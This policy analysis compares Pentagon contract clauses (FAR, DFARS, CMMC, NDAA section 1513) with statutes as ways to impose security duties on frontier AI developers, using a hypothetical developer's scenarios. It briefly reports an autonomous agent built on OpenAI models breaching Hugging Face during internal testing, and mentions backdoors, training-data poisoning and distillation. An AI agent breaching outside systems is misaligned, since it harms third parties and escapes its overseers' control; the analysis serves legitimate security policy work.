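# Security Duties on Frontier AI Developers: Defense Contracts Compared with Legislation

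## What has to be protected, and two ways to require it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Rival firms and foreign intelligence services have reason to want what these companies build, and some governments now impose security duties on these developers. Security duties are legally binding obligations to protect models, code, data or facilities, or to report on their protection. In the United States, such a duty can arise in two ways. First, the government can write it into its agreements to buy AI. The Department of Defense matters most here because it is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes. Second, a legislature can pass a law that binds every developer above some threshold, whether or not the developer sells anything to the state.

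### What a thief or saboteur would want

A developer's most valuable single possession is the file containing its model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to develop it. The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) singled out weights because they condense everything expensive about a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which exclude the cost of data and accumulated engineering. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only computing power to run the copy, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which may be possible to infer from the weights. The thief also avoids the restrictions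 and monitoring that the developer applies to ordinary users.

Size helps the defender. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than a stolen document. Few uses of a model require anyone to read the whole file, so a developer can keep it behind interfaces that allow running but not copying. On the other side, customers expect an online service at all hours, and a developer cannot simply unplug the machines that provide it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked for good. (Where a developer publishes its weights on purpose, guarding its own copies no longer serves any secrecy.)

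Someone who steals the methods behind a model can use them to build the next one, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, covers these methods, which include new architectures, training recipes, ways of cleaning data and techniques for running a model cheaply. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold gain each year. One of its examples is training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers. A rival who had stolen this technique before publication would have gained no finished model, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. However, stolen methods are of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply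 them, whereas stolen weights can be used at once.

Methods are also much harder to protect than weights because they are in code, design documents and researchers' heads. Experts at the study's workshop thought that an idea as consequential as the transformer's attention mechanism, on which modern language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call. A duty to guard weights can mostly concern servers, but a duty to guard methods soon extends to people and involves vetting them, restricting who knows what, and limiting their travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that companies might not manage some of the strictest measures without government help.

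RAND considers training data a less valuable target because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so never had exclusive control of it. Access to clusters, the linked chips on which a developer trains and runs its models, is valuable in itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule of November 16 targeting a loophole through which Chinese developers rented computing power on export-restricted chips in overseas data centers. Those developers paid for their access, whereas an intruder in a frontier developer's cluster would get it for free and might also be able to reach the weights and training code.

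A saboteur wants to alter or disable a model rather than copy it. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, raised this risk to military systems in an October 2026 letter to the defense secretary. According to the news agency IANS, he warned that a malicious employee with enough access could reveal how the armed forces use a model, steal its weights, or insert backdoors (hidden ways in) that compromise defense systems. He cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage, but that case involved theft, and he identified no new espionage incident at the Pentagon's AI suppliers. Both RAND studies also concentrate on theft and mostly leave out tampering, so a drafter who wants a duty against sabotage has less material to draw on.

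### Four layers of a developer's operation

The same assets sit in different places, and a security duty often attaches to a place. Four layers are enough for most purposes.

The government deployment is the copy of a model that serves a government customer, together with its hosting. In May 2026 the Pentagon, under its newer name of War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to run their AI on its classified networks. It said more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. A spy inside a government deployment would find the questions staff typed and the documents they supplied, as well as the developer's material. The developer may also serve government users through another company's system. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, runs on classified networks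 through a system of the software contractor Palantir, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026).

The commercial service is the set of websites, apps and programming interfaces through which everyone else uses the model. It receives constant traffic from strangers, and a rival can benefit from it without breaking in. In distillation, the rival asks a leading model questions and trains an imitation on the answers. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes accusations that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this.

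Unreleased weights belong to models that a developer has trained or is still training but does not yet offer to customers. Rules that cover only models on sale miss these weights. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test with an unreleased model. Two days later, two members of the House introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore apparently would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach.

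The rest of the development environment, which contains most of the valuable methods, includes the training clusters, code, data, research documents and the people who work with them.

The two layers are not fully separate, because they can hold copies of the same model. If a Pentagon chatbot runs the same model as the public website, a thief can steal the weights from whichever layer is less secure. Strict security around the government's copy then protects the government's conversations and the integrity of its service, but does not keep the model secret.

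### How a contract binds and how a statute binds

A contract binds a developer only if the developer consents to it. *Contract*, a glossary entry from the federal standards agency NIST, defines the term as a mutually binding legal relationship in which the seller must provide supplies or services and the buyer must pay for them. A security clause is part of what the buyer pays for. The developer can accept it, bargain over it, ask for a higher price, or refuse it and lose the sale. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, stresses that such agreements bind only the parties who signed them. The duties normally end with the agreement, unless the parties agree that some, such as secrecy, will outlast it.

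A contract clause need not be limited to the government deployment. A buyer with enough leverage could ask for guards on every cluster the developer owns. What a clause covers depends on bargaining and on the type of agreement. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) describes several ways federal agencies buy AI, each with its own division of rights and leverage. Most commonly, agencies buy it as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. Under an other-transaction agreement, a negotiated deal to which most standard procurement rules do not apply, the protections are whatever the parties write into it. Where a contractor such as Palantir supplies the model as part of a larger system, the developer's obligations may be in a private agreement between the two companies.

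A statute binds anyone who meets its definition, whether or not they agree to it, for as long as they meet it and the law remains in force, so the definition matters a great deal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, six of them US state bills. The American bills often define who is covered by the amount of computing used to build a model, the cost of that computing, or the developer's revenue. They also differ over who in the supply chain has duties. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed obligations on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, while the state's later SB 53 binds only developers. CSIS found that every framework except a proposal by Anthropic called for security measures such as protecting model weights.

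Companies still have some say in a statute, because they can influence the text before it passes. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, according to a journalist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). But a developer that dislikes the resulting law cannot opt out of it, though it could turn down a defense contract.

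The two routes can also combine. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, that would order the defense secretary to write reporting rules on matters such as who has access to model weights. A statute would require these rules, but they would apply only to companies with defense AI deals worth $100 million or more.

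### Four questions for any instrument

Knowing whether an instrument is a contract or a law is therefore less informative than one might expect. It is more useful to ask whom it binds, which layers it covers, what the developer must do, and what follows a breach.

Whether a security duty binds subcontractors and hosting companies matters because the weights may sit on their machines. The developer's obligations can also differ greatly between two instruments that both use the word "security". One may set a technical standard, another may require the developer to publish its own plan and follow it, and a third may require only a report after an incident. A company whose weights are stolen may therefore have broken no duty if it took every prescribed measure. It may also be in breach without any theft if it failed to file a required report.

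A statute can set the same penalty for every developer and have a public authority enforce it. Under a contract, the buyer enforces the terms, and the rules for doing so depend on the type of agreement. Standard federal contracts include a default dispute process. In other-transaction agreements, Tillipman writes, dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies exist only to the extent that the parties negotiated them. The buyer can end the agreement, but it would then lose the product.

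### One developer, two answers

Harrow is a hypothetical developer that earns $900 million a year and used 3 × 10^26 computing operations to train its latest model. It sells the Pentagon only a chatbot on a government network, for $15 million a year. The contract requires Harrow to protect that deployment and the government data in it, and to report intrusions there within 72 hours. A statute, also hypothetical, requires developers to protect the weights of all their models, released or not. It uses two thresholds from California's SB 53, which Broadband Breakfast reports as more than 10^26 operations in training and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

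| What happens | Under the contract | Under the statute |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies Pentagon conversations from the chatbot's host | Covered; Harrow must report it | Not covered; conversations are not weights |
| An intruder copies the current model's weights from the commercial service | Not covered | Covered |
| An employee leaves with the weights of the next model | Not covered | Covered |
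| A researcher describes a new training method to a rival | Not covered | Not covered |
| The Pentagon lets the agreement lapse | Duties end | No change |
| Harrow's revenue falls to $400 million | No change | Duties end |

Different contract terms would change these entries. A contract covering every copy of the model behind the chatbot would include the copies in the commercial service, but not the next model, which the Pentagon has not bought. A contract could cover the whole company, but Harrow would have to agree, and it might well turn down a sale worth less than 2 percent of its revenue if the contract required new security for every cluster. Even the broadest contract with Harrow would not bind a competitor that has the same clusters but no Pentagon business.

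### Why the choice is open

The Pentagon already buys from several frontier developers. In 2025 it announced deals worth up to $200 million each with four of them, before the eight agreements of May 2026. A section of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires a security framework for AI the Pentagon acquires, but as of early December 2026 Congress had passed no general security law for frontier developers. On December 2, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, wrote that states were moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. A day earlier, Lau and colleagues reported that the FRONTIER Act, one of the main House proposals, was back with its Democratic co-author for reworking.

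The executive branch has not filled the gap with a binding rule. President Trump's June 2 order on advanced AI security sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to new models, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses meets in January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support compulsory rules for frontier models, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

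## What the existing defense security clauses cover

Most security terms in the Pentagon's software contracts come from two rulebooks. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) supplies standard clauses for federal agencies, and the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) adds clauses for defense contracts. Three clauses impose most of the duties for unclassified work: FAR 52.204-21 on basic safeguarding, DFARS 252.204-7012 on sensitive defense information, and DFARS 252.204-7021, which requires contractors to show that they comply. None of them mentions model weights, and all three are separate from the AI framework required by section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act. The duties apply to computers that process, store or transmit the government's information. A training cluster that holds no such information normally falls outside all three clauses, whatever else it holds.

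Officials are rewriting both the FAR and the DFARS, so the same clause may appear under two numbers. The FAR Council, which maintains the FAR, first issued model deviations, which are replacement text that agencies can use before formal rulemaking. It has since begun that rulemaking by publishing proposed rules in the Federal Register. The Pentagon set February 1, 2026 as the date for adopting the new FAR text and a rewritten DFARS, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026). The basic safeguarding clause is FAR 52.240-93 in the new text, according to DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23*, while the two DFARS clauses have kept their numbers. The rewritten rules for those two clauses are in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), which the Pentagon revised in July.

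### Basic safeguarding: FAR 52.204-21

This clause protects federal contract information, which *Subpart 4.19* of the FAR defines as non-public information provided by or generated for the government under a contract for a product or service. Almost every contractor holds some, even if it is only a delivery schedule. Under a chatbot contract, officials' questions and the chatbot's answers would probably qualify. Weights that the developer had already trained for general sale would not, because the developer did not generate them for the government under the contract.

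The duties are modest. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026) cites examples such as limiting access to authorized users, controlling physical access to machines and using basic protection against malicious code. The clause sets no deadline for reporting an intrusion. A contractor must pass the same terms on to subcontractors whose systems may hold the information, unless those subcontractors supply only off-the-shelf products.

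### Sensitive defense information: DFARS 252.204-7012

The DFARS clause covers a narrower class of information and requires much more of contractors. It protects "covered defense information", which is, roughly, controlled unclassified information (CUI) connected with a defense contract. The information must belong to a category that law, regulation or government-wide policy protects, such as technical data with a military use. It must also be information that the Pentagon identified in the contract and supplied, or that the contractor collected, developed, received, used or stored in support of the work.

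The applicable security standard depends on whose system holds the information. If the contractor operates a cloud service on the government's behalf, a separate clause, DFARS 252.239-7010, sets the requirements. A chatbot hosted only for the Pentagon would probably fall under that clause. For the contractor's own systems, the standard is NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, which lists 110 requirements covering areas such as access control, monitoring and incident response. A contractor can ask the Pentagon's chief information officer to accept an equally effective alternative to any of them.

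A contractor that stores such information with an outside cloud company must ensure that the provider meets requirements equivalent to the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the government's security review scheme for cloud services, and complies with the clause's incident rules. In November, the contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace settled a False Claims Act case for $13 million over Justice Department allegations that included a failure to do this, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

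When a contractor discovers a cyber incident affecting a covered system or the information on it, several duties follow:

- It must work out which computers, data and user accounts the intruder compromised, and report to the Pentagon within 72 hours of the discovery.
- It must hand over any malicious software that it isolates.
- It must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give the Pentagon access for forensic analysis on request.

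The Department of War tells contracting officers not to treat an incident report, by itself, as evidence of inadequate security, which removes one reason for a contractor to withhold one.

Two limits of the clause matter for an AI developer. The clause defines a cyber incident as an action taken through computer networks, so a researcher who describes a training method to a rival in person has not caused one. The clause's definition of adequate security mentions unauthorized modification, but NIST SP 800-171 is mainly about keeping CUI confidential and offers less protection against tampering with a model.

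Under the clause's flow-down requirement, contractors must include it, unaltered, in subcontracts that involve covered defense information, including those for commercial services. A developer that supplies its model through a larger contractor therefore has to comply if that information reaches its own systems. If the larger contractor runs the model on its own servers and the developer never receives the information, the developer has no covered system to protect.

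### Proof of compliance: the CMMC clause

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds checks on whether contractors meet these duties. The level a contractor needs depends on the information it handles. The Pentagon planned to introduce the checks in phases, with a start date for requiring each kind.

| CMMC level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
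| 1 | Federal contract information | Basic safeguarding | The contractor, every year | Allowed |
| 2 (self) | CUI | NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor, every three years | Allowed |
| 2 (third party) | CUI | NIST SP 800-171 | An accredited outside firm, every three years | Suspended |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programs | NIST SP 800-171 plus enhanced requirements | Pentagon assessors, every three years | Suspended |

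Phase 1 of CMMC, with self-assessments, began on November 10, 2025. Third-party assessments were to follow a year later, Level 3 in 2027 and full application in 2028, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the later phases. Suppliers had complained of long waits for auditors and compliance costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). Contracting officers must remove the suspended requirements from open solicitations and, eventually, from existing contracts. In October, a task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in place when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on November 18.

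Both safeguarding clauses remain in force during the pause, and the Pentagon will still carry out some assessments itself, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). But Level 3 was the part of the scheme aimed at well-resourced, persistent intruders, whom a frontier developer has most reason to fear. The rewritten DFARS still provides that, from November 10, 2028, the CMMC clause will go into every contract that requires a contractor to handle government information on its own systems, except purchases of off-the-shelf products. That date is doubtful now that all CMMC milestones are on hold.

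Large contractors can still ask more of their suppliers than the Pentagon does. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, which assesses contractors and so has an interest in the subject, only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said the companies above them had paused their CMMC demands. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that most had not heard whether those demands were paused or continuing.

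CMMC assesses systems, so one company can hold different levels for different networks. Before an award, the contracting officer checks that the bidder has the required status for each system that will handle government information under the contract. At Level 2, the assessment also covers equipment that provides security for those systems, such as a login service, even if no CUI passes through it. A contractor can exclude a machine that cannot handle CUI, provides no such security and is physically or logically separate from the machines that handle CUI. A developer therefore has good reason to build a small, isolated network for defense work to keep the rest of the company out of the assessment.

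The boundary is only as clear as the government's labels. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that witnesses at the November hearing complained that inconsistent marking leads companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection. Chatbots make controlled information harder to identify, since officials can paste in a paragraph from a controlled document without its markings, and the developer may be unable to recognize it.

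### Can model weights be CUI?

CUI is information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to control. Weights that a developer trained with its own money for its own products do not meet the first part of this definition, however valuable they are. The federal CUI regulation, 32 CFR part 2002, expressly excludes information that a private company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was created or held for one.

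The DFARS probably does not cover the weights of a general-purpose chatbot, although a lawyer could argue from its wording that it does. Covered defense information includes information that a contractor uses in support of a contract, and a developer uses its weights to run the Pentagon's chatbot. The definition of technical information also includes data sets and executable code. But the information must also belong to a protected category. The likeliest is controlled technical information, which must have a military or space application and be subject to controls on its release. A model developed for targeting might qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot would have difficulty. The Pentagon also explained in the Federal Register (2016) that it was revising its definition to match the CUI rule, which makes it unlikely that the word "used" was meant to turn a contractor's private property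 into government information.

If the developer delivers a copy of the weights to the Pentagon, officials may have to treat that copy as controlled unclassified information (CUI), because CUI categories include confidential business information. But this does not extend protection to the copies the developer keeps.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a finished model on a smaller set of data, can change whether the model's weights count as CUI. Suppose the Pentagon supplies maintenance manuals marked as CUI and pays for a model tuned on them. The developer has created the new weights for the government. Models can also memorize and reproduce passages from their training data, so a thief with the tuned weights might be able to recover parts of the manuals. One could argue that the weights are not CUI because most of the numbers in them reveal nothing about any manual, and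 the clauses do not settle the question. A cautious developer would treat the tuned weights, intermediate copies and training logs as CUI, and secure the training servers accordingly.

The clauses would still not cover the original model. Some fine-tuning methods leave its weights unchanged and store everything learned from the new data in a small additional file. With these methods, only that file and the data would need protection. A developer can also avoid the question of whether fine-tuned weights are covered by having the chatbot look up the manuals when someone asks about them. This changes no weights, but the clauses would still cover the servers that hold the manuals.

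If a developer used Pentagon conversations to train its next general model, however, CUI would enter the main training cluster, and the security duty would apply there too. Few developers would want this, and few officials would agree to it.

### Exemptions for commercial products

Both DFARS clauses apply to commercial products and services, except in contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items. A COTS item is a product that a company sells in substantial quantities on the open market and offers to the government without modification. The exception makes sense for standard packaged software, since the seller never receives government data.

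The exemption for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items may cover some AI products but not others. An unmodified model that an agency installs on its own machines is plausibly a COTS item. A hosted chatbot fits the definition less well because it is a service, and the definition refers to items of supply. A version tuned for military users is no longer the same product that other customers buy. Because the contract must be solely for COTS items, adding a tuned version or a support service that handles controlled unclassified information (CUI) could also make the security clauses apply.

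Agencies buy commercial services under FAR part 12, which has fewer mandatory clauses and lets the seller keep more of its usual terms. But the Department of War instructs contracting officers to include DFARS 252.204-7012 in part 12 purchases as well, so a developer that sells a hosted model on commercial terms is still subject to it.

Section 803 of the House version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would limit the clauses that the Pentagon can apply to commercial products. Its effect on security would depend on whether the safeguarding clauses still applied and whether a hosted model counted as a commercial product. If DFARS 252.204-7012 no longer applied, the Pentagon would have to negotiate for the incident reports and forensic access that it now gets by default.

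### Sabotage of national security systems

Contracting officers include another clause, DFARS 252.239-7018, when they buy information technology that is a national security system, is part of one or supports one. The clause does not depend on where government information is located. National security systems serve purposes such as intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. Routine payroll, finance and logistics applications do not count.

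The clause requires the contractor to mitigate supply chain risk in what it provides. The Department of War defines that risk to include an adversary's sabotage of a system's design, production or operation to spy on, disrupt or degrade the system. A backdoor that an adversary inserted into a model during training would fit this definition, even if the training cluster had never held a Pentagon document. This standard clause therefore has some bearing on the development environment, but it prescribes no particular controls there. It is also a poor fit for the theft of weights, because theft leaves the Pentagon's own system working as before.

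### What classified work adds

The safeguarding clauses and CMMC cover only unclassified systems. A separate clause, FAR 52.240-92 (52.204-2 before the rewrite), places companies that need access to classified information under the National Industrial Security Program. The program has mattered more to AI developers since the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements to put commercial models on its classified networks.

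A company first needs a facility clearance, which is a government decision that it is eligible for access to classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company. The most senior manager at the facility, the security officer and the official in charge of insider threats all need personal clearances, as do the employees who will handle classified material. Other directors and executives do not need clearances if the company formally excludes them from access.

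The review of foreign ownership covers the whole company. The company must disclose foreign ties such as shareholders, directors, debts and income. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then considers whether a foreign interest could use its influence to gain access to classified information or harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A board resolution may be enough for a small foreign stake, but the agency can require an owner with a controlling stake to hand most of its powers to government-approved US citizens with security clearances. The review could affect how a frontier developer raises money abroad, but it is meant to protect classified work and sets no security standard for unreleased models.

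An insider threat program is narrower. The company has to train its cleared employees, monitor activity on its classified systems, and collect and report signs that someone with a clearance may be a danger. The program would cover the malicious employee in Senator Banks's letter if he were a cleared engineer on a classified deployment, but it would not cover an uncleared researcher who could copy the next model's weights, unless the company chose to include him.

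Physical security rules apply where a company keeps or processes classified material. If its cleared engineers work only at government sites, its own offices may not need secure rooms. Putting a copy of a model on a classified network does not make the developer's other copies classified.

### Scoping one chatbot contract

For example, suppose that Harrow, the hypothetical developer with a $15 million Pentagon contract, hosts its chatbot on cloud servers reserved for the Pentagon. Its contract contains the standard clauses, and officials may enter CUI into the chatbot but not classified information. Harrow has also fine-tuned the chatbot's model on maintenance manuals marked as CUI. The chatbot is not part of a national security system.

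| Harrow's system | Government information on it | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot servers | Questions and answers, some containing CUI | Cloud clause and incident reporting |
| Support desk, which receives logs and screenshots | CUI | NIST SP 800-171; CMMC Level 2 self-assessment if required |
| Fine-tuning servers and tuned weights | Manuals, and perhaps traces of them in the weights | The same as for the support desk |
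| Backup of the manuals with an outside cloud company | CUI | FedRAMP Moderate or equivalent |
| Contract team's email and schedules | Federal contract information | Basic safeguarding; CMMC Level 1 if required |
| Login service for the support desk | None, but it protects a system with CUI | The relevant parts of a Level 2 assessment |
| Public chatbot running the original model | None | Nothing |
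| Cluster training the next model | None | Nothing |
| Researchers' documents and laptops | None | Nothing |

The last three rows contain nearly everything a rival developer would want. Harrow might gain some protection there by accident, for example if the researchers and the support desk share a login service that Harrow strengthens for the assessment. But Harrow could instead give the support desk its own login service, which would leave the researchers' login no stronger than before.

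Suppose an intruder breaks into the support desk and moves into the training cluster. Harrow has to report the incident within 72 hours because the support desk is a covered system. It also has to examine other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached, including the cluster, but only to find out whether any covered defense information was compromised. Even if the intruder copied the next model's weights, Harrow would not have broken any of these clauses by leaving the cluster poorly guarded. If the intruder had entered only the cluster, Harrow would not have had to tell the Pentagon.

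## Security rules written for the Pentagon's AI suppliers

The standard defense clauses protect the government's information, so most of a frontier developer's own property falls outside them. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy, requires the Pentagon to decide how suppliers should secure the AI it acquires, and then to make them do so. The section's definition of what needs protection includes weights, training data and training methods. But it puts no duty on any supplier until the secretary of defense acts. Senators have since introduced two bills that would make suppliers tell the Pentagon far more about their security, but neither has become law.

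### What section 1513 covers

The section protects "covered artificial intelligence and machine learning technology". According to the statutory text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, this means an AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and all associated components involved in developing and deploying it. Congress listed five kinds of component:

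- source code;
- the numerical parameters of the trained system, including model weights;
- details of any methods and algorithms used to develop it;
- data used in its development;
- software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy.

The list is open-ended, so the chips and buildings a developer uses for training might count too. Methods would be the most demanding to protect, because a rule would have to cover the people who know them as well as the servers.

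A company is a "covered entity" if it has a contract "or other agreement" with the Pentagon under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology. A cloud company that only stores a model's weights under such an agreement could therefore have duties too. A developer that supplies the Pentagon only through another company has no such agreement, so it is not a covered entity. In the arrangement through which Palantir supplied Claude, for example, Palantir would be the covered entity. The Pentagon could make Palantir pass the duty down to Anthropic, but section 1513 does not require the Pentagon to do so.

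The words "other agreement" probably include other-transaction agreements (OTs), which amending the DFARS would not by itself change. Congress seems to have allowed for this by letting the secretary "take other similar action" instead of amending the DFARS. He could use that power to put the same duties into OTs.

### What the framework must contain

The Pentagon must first write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards. The framework must address counterfeit parts and poisoned training data in the supply chain, tampering with AI systems by adversaries, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Sabotage thus gets as much attention as theft, unlike in NIST SP 800-171.

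Congress was less thorough about insiders. Section 1513 requires the framework to address risks posed to and by the workforce "of the Department of Defense" but does not mention the developer's employees. It therefore does not expressly require the Pentagon to address the risk of a malicious employee at a supplier, which Senator Banks raised in his October letter. The secretary can still include developers' employees, because the framework must cover all relevant aspects of security and the listed risks are only a minimum.

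Security requirements must be proportional to the risk that theft of the AI or tampering with it would pose to national security or foreign policy, regardless of the contract's size. A frontier model that the Pentagon rents for a few million dollars a year could need stronger protection than a simple parts-forecasting program that costs far more.

Congress wanted a stricter tier of requirements for the most capable AI systems, which are of greatest interest to hostile hackers. The toughest requirements in this tier must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons. This standard is loose because national security systems do not all have the same controls, but it could still be very demanding for a commercial company. A developer could probably meet it when running an isolated copy of its model for the Pentagon. Meeting it on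 a research cluster that hundreds of engineers use every day would be harder, and might require vetting those engineers and disconnecting the cluster from ordinary networks.

Congress also asked the Pentagon, where feasible, to design these extra requirements for all its software and add AI-specific components as needed. One sensible component would be a limit on how quickly data can leave a server that holds model weights, because weights are very large files.

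The framework must, as far as feasible, draw on existing NIST publications and extend existing Pentagon schemes, including CMMC. This would save work, but CMMC would be hard to extend because the AI covered by section 1513 may sit on servers outside the systems that CMMC assesses. The Pentagon would need a new way to decide which parts of a developer's network to assess. It has also suspended Level 3, the part of CMMC closest to the stricter tier.

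### The cost of slowing AI down

Section 1513 gives the secretary reasons to limit the requirements. He must consider their benefits and drawbacks for the Pentagon, national security and American technological leadership. In particular, he must weigh the harm from slowing AI development and deployment against the reduction in security risks. As far as practicable, he must also tailor the requirements narrowly to the technology each company handles and the work it does. A company that only hosts a model, for example, should not have to secure the training process.

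A developer could use this test to oppose a strict draft rule, for example by arguing that vetting every researcher would delay its next model by months. The secretary could reply that theft of the model would erase the lead that moving quickly was meant to gain. Congress did not say how to weigh delay against the risk of theft, so a secretary focused on speed and one worried about espionage could write very different rules from the same text.

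Under the enacted text, the secretary "shall" amend the DFARS or take similar action, so he cannot lawfully decide to do nothing. Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* describes a committee version that would "authorize" him to amend it. The difference matters less because Congress set no deadline for him to act.

### What binds the Pentagon now, and what will bind suppliers later

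AGORA classifies section 1513 as a law that applies mainly to the government, and for now that is right. The Pentagon has to write the framework, seek help from industry and academia, and include a plan with milestones, funding and measures of progress. The section's only deadline is for an update to the congressional defense committees, due 180 days after enactment. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* gives that date as June 16, 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered the update or has begun to draft a rule for suppliers.

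The neighboring section 1512 required a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within the same 180 days and a report to Congress by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline.

Suppliers will have duties under section 1513 only once the Pentagon turns the framework into contract terms. A DFARS amendment normally goes through public comment and then applies to new contracts, so a developer with a long agreement might not be bound by the new clause for years unless the Pentagon negotiates a change. The Pentagon can move faster with a class deviation, as it did when it replaced much of the DFARS in February 2026.

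CMMC is a discouraging precedent. As Crowell & Moring point out, it began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act and took years to finalize. Its first phase started almost six years after that act became law. If the AI requirements took equally long, they would first appear in contracts in late 2031. They could come sooner, because the Pentagon now has a scheme to build on, but section 1513 does not require the Pentagon to move faster.

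Some suppliers may prepare anyway. The law firm Freshfields expects the AI requirements to follow the pattern of the earlier cyber clauses. Companies that accepted those clauses without investing in compliance later had to settle with the Justice Department, while companies that prepared early gained an advantage over competitors. A developer that expects the same has a commercial reason to secure its systems before any rule exists, but it has to guess what the rule will require.

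### Has the Pentagon "acquired" the model behind a chatbot?

The word "acquired" largely determines how much of a developer's operation section 1513 covers. Harrow, the hypothetical developer, runs the Pentagon's chatbot on a tuned version of the general model behind its public chatbot. It is training that model's successor on a separate cluster.

On a narrow reading, the Pentagon has acquired a service, with no copy of the weights and no right to one. The covered system is the government deployment, and the covered components are whatever Harrow uses to build and run it for the Pentagon. Several parts of section 1513 support this reading. The framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the Pentagon "from the use of such technologies", and the Pentagon's chatbot would work as before if a thief copied weights from the public chatbot. The list of risks concerns AI systems "of the Department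 of Defense", a phrase that does not easily describe a commercial training cluster. The order to tailor requirements narrowly also supports this reading.

On a broad reading, buying the service is enough to make the system a covered one, and the definition then includes everything involved in developing it. That would include the original weights, since Harrow made the tuned model from them, and the code, data and methods that produced the original model. The list of components is the best evidence for this reading. A customer of a hosted chatbot never receives its training data or the details of its training methods, so a rule confined to the government deployment would leave them unprotected. The risk test also refers to national security and foreign policy, which are wider concerns than the operation of the Pentagon's own systems. The word "acquired" does not count strongly against this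 reading, because procurement rules use "acquisition" for services as well as goods.

Nothing in the definition limits it to AI that the Pentagon pays a company to build, though a defender of the narrow reading could reasonably argue that the list is there for such systems. If the Pentagon commissions a targeting model, the developer creates the data and methods as part of the work, and it makes sense to protect them.

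| Harrow's asset | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon chatbot and its tuned weights | Covered | Covered |
| Original model's weights in the public chatbot | Not covered | Covered |
| Code, data and methods used to train the original model | Not covered | Covered |
| Weights of the next model | Not covered | Not covered until the Pentagon acquires that model |
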